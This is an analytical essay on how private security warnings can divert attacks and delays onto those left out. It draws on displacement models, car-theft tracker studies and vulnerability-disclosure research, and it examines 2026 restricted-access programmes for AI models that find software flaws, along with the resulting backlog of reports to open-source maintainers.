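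Operators respond by capping what each customer can send. Cloudflare planned a traffic budget for each customer, and GitHub's *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026) announced tighter limits because some heavy use, even when legitimate, was straining shared infrastructure. A cap keeps customers from adding agents without limit after good news or retrying without limit after bad news. They can still use less, which is the response that helped in the stay-away example.

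## Threat warnings and attackers who change targets

The routing model assumes that an incident doesn't change in response to anyone. A road accident, for example, happens in the same place whether or not anyone hears about it. This assumption fails for *threat information*, meaning information about a danger from someone who can react to defences, because an attacker may choose a target according to which deployments are prepared. A deployment that blocks an attack causes no congestion for others. But if the attacker then turns to a deployment that can't block it, the warning has only moved the damage. Economists and criminologists call this *displacement*.

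### A hundred attacks on a hundred deployments

Suppose 100 AI deployments share a weakness and attackers can make 100 attacks. A deployment with a warning blocks every attack. Any attack on a deployment without one succeeds and causes one loss. If no deployment has a warning, attackers spread their attacks evenly and each deployment suffers one loss.

If 50 deployments get a warning and attackers can see which ones, all 100 attacks go to the other 50. Total losses stay at 100, and each unwarned deployment takes two losses instead of one. If 90 get the warning, the other ten take ten losses each. If attackers can't see which deployments have the warning, they keep spreading their attacks evenly. Many of those attacks fail, and the unwarned deployments still take one loss each.

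| Deployments warned | Visible: total losses | Visible: losses per unwarned deployment | Hidden: total losses | Hidden: losses per unwarned deployment | Hidden, if attacks pay only at 30% success: total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column assumes that an attack is worth making only if it succeeds at least 30 per cent of the time. With hidden warnings, an attack succeeds with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the share of deployments with the warning, so attackers give up once that share exceeds 70 per cent. The 71st warning prevents all 30 remaining losses, although the deployment that receives it would have suffered only one of them. With visible warnings, the 30 per cent condition makes no difference, because attackers choose only targets where they are sure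 to succeed.

Warning every deployment ends the losses in every column, whereas on some congested roads the later warnings left drivers worse off overall. If attackers can see the warnings, the first 99 leave total losses unchanged and the last one eliminates them. The relative value of information here rises from 2 losses when half the deployments are informed to 10 when nine tenths are, whereas in the routing model it never rises with the informed share.

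Real attackers probably fall between the two cases. If they redirected a fifth of the attacks that visible warnings would have blocked, warning 50 deployments would cut total losses to 60 and raise each unwarned deployment's loss from 1 to 1.2.

Hidden warnings are less useful if attackers lose nothing when an attack fails. Suppose 100 attackers each stop after one success, and those who fail the first time choose a second target at random. If 50 of 100 deployments are warned, 75 attackers succeed, and the unwarned deployments suffer 1.5 losses each on average. If attackers can keep trying indefinitely without losing anything, all 100 eventually succeed and hiding the warnings achieves nothing. But if each attempt uses resources worth 30 per cent of what a success would bring, attackers still give up once more than 70 per cent of deployments are warned.

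### Hidden trackers

The best-known evidence on hidden protection comes from car theft. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, police switch it on and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of the car reveals it, so a thief is as likely to take a car with Lojack as one without. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available and more modestly in the rest of the state. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves don't seem to have switched to them.

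They estimated that in high-crime areas an additional device brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. Buyers received less than a tenth of those benefits, so they had too little reason to buy. The 71st deployment in the example is in the same position.

*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), estimates that every three devices installed in central cities prevent one theft a year. It also reports that theft rates fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles after Lojack arrived. These are simple changes over time, so other causes may have contributed.

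Only about 2 per cent of cars had the device, far below the 70 per cent needed for deterrence in the example. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) presents a model that suggests why so few could be enough. Thieves sell many cars to illegal workshops that break them up for parts, and each car a workshop handles carries a separate risk of leading the police there. If 2 per cent of cars have a tracker and any tracker exposes the workshop, a workshop that handles 100 cars has an 87 per cent chance of being discovered. According to NBER, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone.

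A few warned deployments might protect many others in the same way if one failed attack exposed the attacker's whole operation. The warned deployments would have to recognise and report the attack, and somebody would have to act on the report. Attackers working from another country may also risk very little, whereas car thieves risk prison. The size of the Lojack effect is therefore a poor guide to how much hidden warnings would deter attacks on AI deployments.

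### Protection that thieves can recognise

The same device had a different effect in Mexico. From 2001, Ford installed Lojack in all new cars of certain models in some states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) estimated from insurers' records that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 per cent, or 119 a year, while thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 52 per cent, or 22 a year. About 18 per cent of the prevented thefts therefore moved elsewhere. Thefts of these models rose by 156 per cent in the nearest states, but any rise in states more than 320 kilometres away was indistinguishable from chance.

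He found no clear shift to other models. This fits a trade in stolen parts, since a workshop that needs parts for one model can't use those of another. But the estimates are imprecise. Thefts of other models in the protected states may have fallen by several hundred a year or risen by about 160, and a rise of that size would exceed the whole fall in thefts of protected cars. The 18 per cent figure therefore measures only displacement to the closest substitutes, and total displacement could be larger.

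For someone attacking AI agents, the closest substitutes for a target are presumably other deployments with the same model or software. If so, warning only some of a product's customers is most likely to shift attacks to its other customers.

The Mexican programme also provides a small test of partly hidden protection. After a year, owners had to pay to keep the tracking service. About 60 per cent did, but thieves couldn't tell which cars still had it. Theft was 51 per cent lower in the first year of a car's life and 44 per cent lower in the second. Losing the service on two fifths of the cars made little difference, although some thieves may not have known that owners could let it lapse.

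Thieves can also guess which targets are protected when the protection is invisible. From October 1998, every new car sold in the European Union had to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the key. The device couldn't be seen from outside, but thieves could judge a car's age, which Dutch number plates made easier. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) estimated that the rule cut Dutch car theft by about half on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for displacement. Each prevented theft cost around €1,500, a fraction of what a theft costs society. But displacement to older cars was substantial for the first ten years. Australia introduced a similar rule in 2001. In *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia*, Kriven and Ziersch (2007) also found that thefts of new cars fell and that theft shifted towards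 older cars without the device.

In both Mexico and the Netherlands, thieves replaced only some of the thefts that protection prevented. The table's visible case assumes they replace all of them, so it looks too pessimistic for cars. A car thief needs time and effort to find another target. Finding one may be much easier for an attacker who can reach any deployment over a network, but none of these studies measures that.

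Attackers may be able to work out who received a warning even if the list of recipients is secret. They can infer this if a company advertises its membership of an early-warning scheme, or if a scheme has a rule of warning only the largest customers. If a scheme can reach only some deployments, choosing them at random and not naming them would make it harder for attackers to tell which ones were warned.

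### Selling warnings

A seller of warnings can profit from harm to people who don't buy them. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models a company that pays researchers to find software flaws and sells the information to subscribers, who use it to protect themselves. The paper compares this company with CERT, a public body that received reports from volunteers and published free advisories.

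In a simplified version of their model, a researcher and an attacker each have a 50 per cent chance of discovering a flaw during the software's life, and each discovery is equally likely to come at any point in it. The attacker finds the flaw first 37.5 per cent of the time and can then attack everybody. If the researcher finds it first, the danger to other users depends on who hears about it.

| What happens to the researcher's discovery | Subscriber's risk of attack | Non-subscriber's risk of attack |
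|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives a free warning | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Subscribers receive a warning and the company keeps the flaw secret | 37.5% | 50% |
| Subscribers receive a warning and the company then leaks the flaw | 37.5% | 75% |

A subscription removes 12.5 percentage points of risk without a leak and 37.5 with one, so the company can charge three times as much after a leak. Subscribers are no safer than before, and the subscription is worth more only because non-subscribers are worse off.

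In the model, a third of users buy at the most profitable price, with or without a leak. These users have the most to lose and account for about 70 per cent of the possible damage.

In the full model, rewards also make researchers search harder and attackers search less. Even so, users almost always lose more under a company allowed to leak than under free advisories, sometimes even when no volunteer reports anything. Banning leaks helps, but the company then does better than the advisories only if volunteers would report few flaws. The best arrangement is for a public body to pay researchers and warn everyone for free.

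Kannan and Telang identified an incentive but didn't document a company that acted on it. They noted that no law at the time made a company liable for a leak, and that many people in the security business believed firms scared customers to increase demand. A real company would also have to consider its reputation. The model favours free warnings partly because it assumes that everyone who receives one is protected before attackers can use the information. In practice, attackers can read public advisories, and users take time to respond.

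### When attackers read the warning

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 decoy computers to measure attackers' response. Attacks were easy to recognise because the decoys had no legitimate users. The data cover 328 software flaws over nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, but attackers tried to use only 44 of the flaws.

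Flaws published before a patch existed drew 0.74 more attacks per computer per day than flaws that stayed secret. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public cut attacks by 0.48 a day. Releasing one for a secret flaw added 0.25 a day, though that increase could be due to chance. The first attack came after 16 days on average when a flaw was published with a patch, and after 40 days when it was published without one. Arora and colleagues infer that patches help attackers work out how to use a flaw.

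These estimates are fragile. In a second analysis, publication still increased attacks, but by only 0.11 a day, and patching a public flaw was associated with 0.17 more attacks instead of fewer. The decoys recorded attempted attacks, including ones that would have failed on a patched computer, so more attacks didn't necessarily mean more damage.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws disclosed to the public in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack was higher. The effect was greater when more flaws were being reported overall. According to a Temple University summary of the study, the total number of attacks didn't change, but they came earlier and the flaw stopped being useful to attackers sooner.

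Attacks can do more damage if they come earlier, even if their number stays the same. If 100 attacks arrive while 80 per cent of deployments are still exposed, 80 succeed, compared with 30 if they arrive once exposure has fallen to 30 per cent.

### The trade between reach and leakage

Each extra recipient of a private warning is one more deployment protected and one more possible source of a leak. Suppose attackers don't yet know of a weakness, and each deployment that receives the warning has a 1 per cent chance of letting it reach them. If attackers learn of the weakness, by a leak or by their own search, every unwarned deployment suffers one loss. When n of 100 deployments have the warning, expected losses are

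(100 − n) × [1 − (1 − s) × 0.99ⁿ],

where s is the chance that attackers find the weakness by themselves.

| Deployments warned | Expected losses if s is 20% | Expected losses if s is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 57.4 |
| 30 | 28.6 | 49.3 |
| 50 | 25.8 | 37.9 |
| 90 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If attackers are unlikely to find the weakness without help, warning 30 deployments is worse than warning nobody, and the whole loss falls on the other 70. Their risk rises from 20 to 41 per cent, although no attack has moved between targets. If attackers would probably find the weakness anyway, warnings reduce total losses from the start. With these leak rates, the dividing line between the two cases is about s = 50 per cent.

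*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion from a model in which software companies disclose flaws by releasing updates. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. AI tools that make the search easier would therefore strengthen the case for disclosure, because secrecy would protect users for less time.

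### What staged disclosure needs

The table's bottom row assumes that everyone can act on a warning immediately. Often they need a fix from the software's maker first, and then time to install it. *Staged disclosure* means telling the maker first, then sometimes selected users, and finally the public.

Suppose the maker needs four weeks to produce a fix. In each week of secrecy, attackers have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the flaw independently. Once the fix is public, half of the deployments still exposed install it by the end of each week, so a deployment stays exposed for two weeks on average. The table shows the expected number of weeks in which attackers know of the flaw and a deployment is unprotected. In the last row, half the deployments receive the fix one week before publication and all of them install it by the end of that week, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they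 leak it.

| Policy | Selected half (weeks exposed) | Other half (weeks exposed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once, before there is a fix | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Keep the flaw secret for a year, with no fix | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Publish with the fix after four weeks | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Give half the deployments the fix a week early | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Waiting for the fix before publishing is much better for everybody than publishing immediately or keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. The head start lowers average exposure further, but leaves the deployments that don't get it worse off. They spend an extra week unprotected, with a 30 per cent chance that attackers know of the flaw by then. If fewer than about 15 per cent of deployments got the head start, even average exposure would be higher than with simultaneous release. The figures count exposure, not attacks, so if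 attackers could see who had the fix, they would switch to deployments without it and add to those deployments' losses.

The advantage of waiting disappears if users can protect themselves without the maker's help. For example, a company might be able to switch off the affected feature of its AI agent until a fix arrives. If deployments did that as quickly as they install fixes, they would be exposed for an average of 2 weeks with immediate publication and 2.5 weeks if they had to wait.

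The benefit of waiting also depends on how well the maker uses the time. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the period before publication as a way to influence the speed and quality of the maker's patch. Arora and colleagues cite a 2004 model in which neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was best, and a public body could shorten the waiting period to speed up the maker. They also cite evidence from 2005 that early disclosure brought patches sooner. A private warning with no publication date removes the pressure of a deadline.

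*As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) describes how security companies in the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group that exchanges threat information, see one another's research before publication. Brown, whose company is a member, argues that attackers' use of AI makes quick sharing more important. The article gives no figures on attacks against non-members, so it does not show whether the arrangement protects them or diverts attacks to them. The same question applies to the restricted-access programmes of 2026.

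A head start is hardest to justify when attackers already know of the flaw. In the example, an exclusive week would then shorten exposure by a week for everyone in the selected half and lengthen it by a week for everyone else, leaving the average unchanged.

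## Restricted access to AI-found software flaws in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a selected group a head start of this kind. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered the model to organisations that could use it for defence instead of releasing it generally.

### Who got access

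Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip maker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover use across all participants. An update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that most partners had found hundreds each.

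On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, adding sectors such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

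Ten days later, the members lost access. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) recounts that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, on 12 June. Anthropic restored both on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

By December anyone doing security work could apply for access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all including Mythos models. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. The highest covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Glasswing's members moved to this tier in October. Everyone else can use Claude Fable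 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

OpenAI took a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme launched in February 2026 that relaxes its models' restrictions for people who verify their identity. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that, by September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, the wider programme that now includes Trusted Access.

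However, OpenAI also keeps its most permissive models for a smaller group. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a basic tier called Blue and a higher one called Red. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, the specialised model in Red completed 95 per cent and the general model in Blue 2 per cent. The two companies began with different ideas about who should decide, but their systems now look much alike.

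### The model, the findings and the time to act

Glasswing's members could have an advantage over outsiders because they could use the model, knew what it had found, or had time to act before attackers caught up. A member could have any one of these advantages without the others.

The value of using Mythos is disputed. Daniel Stenberg (2026) leads curl, data-transfer software with around 30 billion installations. In *curl up 2026 summary* and neighbouring posts on his blog, he says that the Linux Foundation's security project offered him access to the model and he signed the contract, but the access never came. Somebody else eventually scanned curl for him. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the curl team judged one to be real, with low severity. Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it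 found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had.

He added that curl is only one project and that Mythos might do better elsewhere. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so there was less left to find. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with Claude Opus 4.6. So Mythos seems to have been a large advantage for some software but a negligible one for curl.

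Knowledge of the findings was a separate privilege. A partner learned about the flaws in its own code. Anthropic usually sent findings about open-source software, which anyone can read and use, to one of six security firms for checking and then to the maintainers. By convention, the public learns the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a fix, whichever comes first. Anthropic expected partners to share information with one another where they could. If that included unfixed flaws in common software, partners could have protected themselves before outsiders knew of the danger.

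In August Anthropic began offering customers a model's findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct a model, and that giving them only a patch or an alert is much safer. Business customers can now have Mythos scan their own code, but they can't ask it for anything else. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with security companies, which use its models in their products without giving customers direct access.

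How long members had to act depended on how soon other companies would have comparable models. In June, Anthropic expected many of those companies to have them within 6 to 12 months. A member passed most of the benefit on to others if it used that time to fix a widely used product, but none if it secured only its internal systems.

### How outsiders gain and how they lose

People who had never heard of Glasswing benefited from the Firefox fixes as soon as they updated their browser. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw, which the maintainers have fixed, would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Outsiders who install such updates benefit in the same way as uninformed drivers whose road clears because other people heard about an accident.

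This doesn't help with software that nobody inside the programme maintains, such as a booking system that one hospital commissioned for itself. Anthropic favoured members whose code many people depend on. This is a sensible way to protect the most people, but it leaves out the software with the fewest maintainers. The hospital is worse off than the members, but its system already had flaws. The hospital is worse off than it would have been without Glasswing only if attackers turn to it because the members have become harder to attack.

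The Linux Foundation has set up Akrites with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI to fix flaws in critical open-source software. Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, according to the announcement quoted by Openwall (2026).

Published fixes can also harm outsiders by showing attackers where to look. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from the autumn, Stenberg describes an "army" of researchers who feed curl's newly announced flaws and fixes to AI models to look for similar mistakes. Attackers can do the same. An organisation that takes months to install updates may therefore be in more danger after a fix is published than if the flaw had stayed undiscovered. It still gains on balance if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway.

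### The queue for fixes

In May Anthropic wrote that software security was now limited by checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. OpenAI reached the same conclusion a month later in *Daybreak* (2026). Anthropic's public count, updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), covers flaws of every severity that its models found in open-source software.

| Stage | Number of findings |
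|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were recent, and some unchecked ones may be false alarms, so the eventual share should be higher. But in this table, a flaw counts as fixed once maintainers release a fix, even if users haven't installed it.

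The security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 were already known, but Anthropic says it has left many real flaws unreported because it lacks the capacity. Anthropic and a security firm know about these flaws, but the people who could fix them don't. VulnCheck, a security company, asks how many of them attackers will find and use before Anthropic reports them.

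Fixes are in short supply mainly for open-source software. Companies that used a public Claude model to scan their own code fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies could change the code themselves, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Research cited by OpenAI found that in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

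More finders can slow the repair of the worst flaws even if every report is accurate. Suppose a team handles 10 reports a week in random order and can't tell how serious a flaw is until it has worked through the report. If one finder sends 40 reports, two of which describe severe flaws, the team takes 2.05 weeks on average to fix a severe flaw. If five finders each send 40 reports that include the same two severe flaws, the average rises to 3.35 weeks, even though each severe flaw appears five times among the 200 reports. The delay is the same whether the other 190 reports describe new minor flaws or repeat the same 38, provided every report takes equally long to handle.

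If the extra finders had discovered different severe flaws, the average wait would be about ten weeks, but the team would eventually fix ten of them instead of two. A longer queue isn't harmful if it contains dangerous flaws that nobody would otherwise have reported. Duplicates and trivial reports are the clearest waste. Sorting helps a great deal. If a quick look, taking a tenth of the usual time, could identify a severe flaw, the team with 200 reports could fix each one in about half a week.

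When reports arrive continuously, the wait rises fastest as their volume nears the team's capacity, as in the review queues described earlier. Stenberg's account suggests that curl is close to that point. In May he was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and handling them took almost all his time. The reports were also better than ever. Invented flaws, a common complaint about AI in earlier years, had practically disappeared since the spring, so the workload now came from accurate reports.

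In November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was wrong in a way that would have created the weakness it described if the maintainers had followed its advice. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved when Stenberg wrote about them, and he was considering whether to stay in the programme.

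The overload of reports has also led the curl project to keep fewer flaws secret. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives "bad people a slightly longer window of opportunity". Too many reports can therefore expose users to attack even when everyone who finds a flaw behaves responsibly.

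However, curl's experience doesn't show that severe flaws now wait longer. As of May the project hadn't published a high-severity flaw since October 2023, and Stenberg says the team could quickly rate over 90 per cent of submissions below that level. The evidence from other projects is thinner. Anthropic reported in May that several maintainers were short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down. The serious flaws it found took two weeks to patch on average, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison.

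Part of the remedy is to send maintainers tested patches with the reports, which should take less of their time to handle. OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays security researchers to check findings, remove duplicates and prepare fixes in consultation with each project. By the autumn, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* programme page, it had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. That is about a quarter of the issues, twice the share that maintainers had fixed in Anthropic's count, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI counts accepted patches and works with projects that agreed to take part.

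### Head starts, wider access and shared information

The argument for giving some defenders a head start is that nobody knew how to give the model to every defender without also giving it to attackers. Anthropic wrote in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. A full release could therefore have caused more harm than it prevented. Starting with the makers of widely used software also gave people without access the largest share of the benefit.

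The argument is weaker for everything Anthropic could have shared without sharing the model, such as scans and finished patches. Anthropic began offering Mythos scans to business customers only in August. Choosing the members also gave Anthropic a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access.

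OpenAI's case for wider access is strongest for defenders who look after systems that nobody else will check. But many of these defenders have few staff, and a tool is of little use to a team with no time to act on its results. OpenAI has committed $1 billion over six months to subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. It is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among US public-sector organisations. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US government order in June told CISA, the national cybersecurity agency, to make AI security tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities.

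The effect of wider access depends on what people scan. A utility that checks and repairs its own systems doesn't give anyone else more reports to handle, but a thousand newly approved researchers scanning the same open-source library could overwhelm its maintainers. OpenAI argues that maintainers shouldn't receive more reports without more capacity to fix the flaws.

Hersman proposes a public "AI threat fusion center" to improve the exchange of information between the government and AI companies. She describes the June shutdown of Mythos as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along, without agreed facts. Companies know what their models can do, but much of what is known about hostile actors' plans remains classified. Hersman expects the problem to be worse in biology, which has no established channels for sharing such information. She cites similar proposals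 from three research organisations, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal for a single federal point to collect information on AI risks. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's.

A centre like this could spread warnings beyond one company's customers, as the public body does in Kannan and Telang's model. But if only officials and leading AI companies could see the information, the centre would replace one privileged group with another. The people left out would benefit only if the centre had a duty to pass on warnings they could use. Its collection of unfixed flaws would also be very attractive to thieves.

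Two other efforts deal more directly with the queue. The same June order called for a clearinghouse led by the US Treasury to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and set priorities for fixing them. A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes that the clearinghouse will have to fit in with several existing bodies for sharing security information. Akrites plans a single process for reporting open-source flaws, and on its website gives the example of a library that receives the same flaw from five reporters in a week. In the worked example, merging such duplicates would bring the wait for a severe flaw back to about two weeks.

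Akrites also insists on keeping flaws confidential until fixes are ready. Jonathan Corbet objects that a flaw AI models can find isn't really secret, and that treating it as secret may only slow the fix. His objection is persuasive for flaws that widely available models can find, but less so for flaws that only restricted models can find. Nobody knows how many flaws fall into each group.

Most companies in the field now agree that sharing is desirable. In August more than 100 of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an open letter calling on companies to exchange threat information and AI companies to give defenders their best models during major incidents. But the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*).

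### What nobody has measured

To find out whether Glasswing harmed the organisations it left out, researchers would need to know how many successful attacks those organisations suffered and how many they would have suffered without the programme. Comparing attacks before and after April 2026 wouldn't be enough, because attackers' tools were improving at the same time.

A better method would use the staggered admissions to compare organisations admitted in June with similar ones that applied but had to wait. Anthropic presumably knows which organisations had to wait. This comparison would measure the gap in safety between members and outsiders, but it wouldn't show whether the gap came from members becoming safer or outsiders becoming less safe. To find that out, researchers could compare outsiders that closely resemble members, such as banks of a similar size, with outsiders that don't. Attackers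 deterred from targeting members would probably move to the similar outsiders, just as car thieves in Mexico moved to the same models in nearby states.

Researchers would also need to know how soon attacks on each flaw begin and how long members and outsiders take to install the fix. They could test the effect of congestion by comparing how long the same projects took to repair severe flaws before and after AI-assisted reports surged.

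Anthropic has published a ledger containing a dated digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 findings by 2 November. Anthropic reveals the details of each finding once its disclosure period ends, and *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how outsiders can check that the details match the fingerprint. By comparing the ledger's dates with records of real attacks, researchers could count how often attackers used a flaw that Anthropic knew about but the maintainers didn't.

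As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the numbers of flaws found, reported and fixed, but not the numbers of attacks on members and outsiders.
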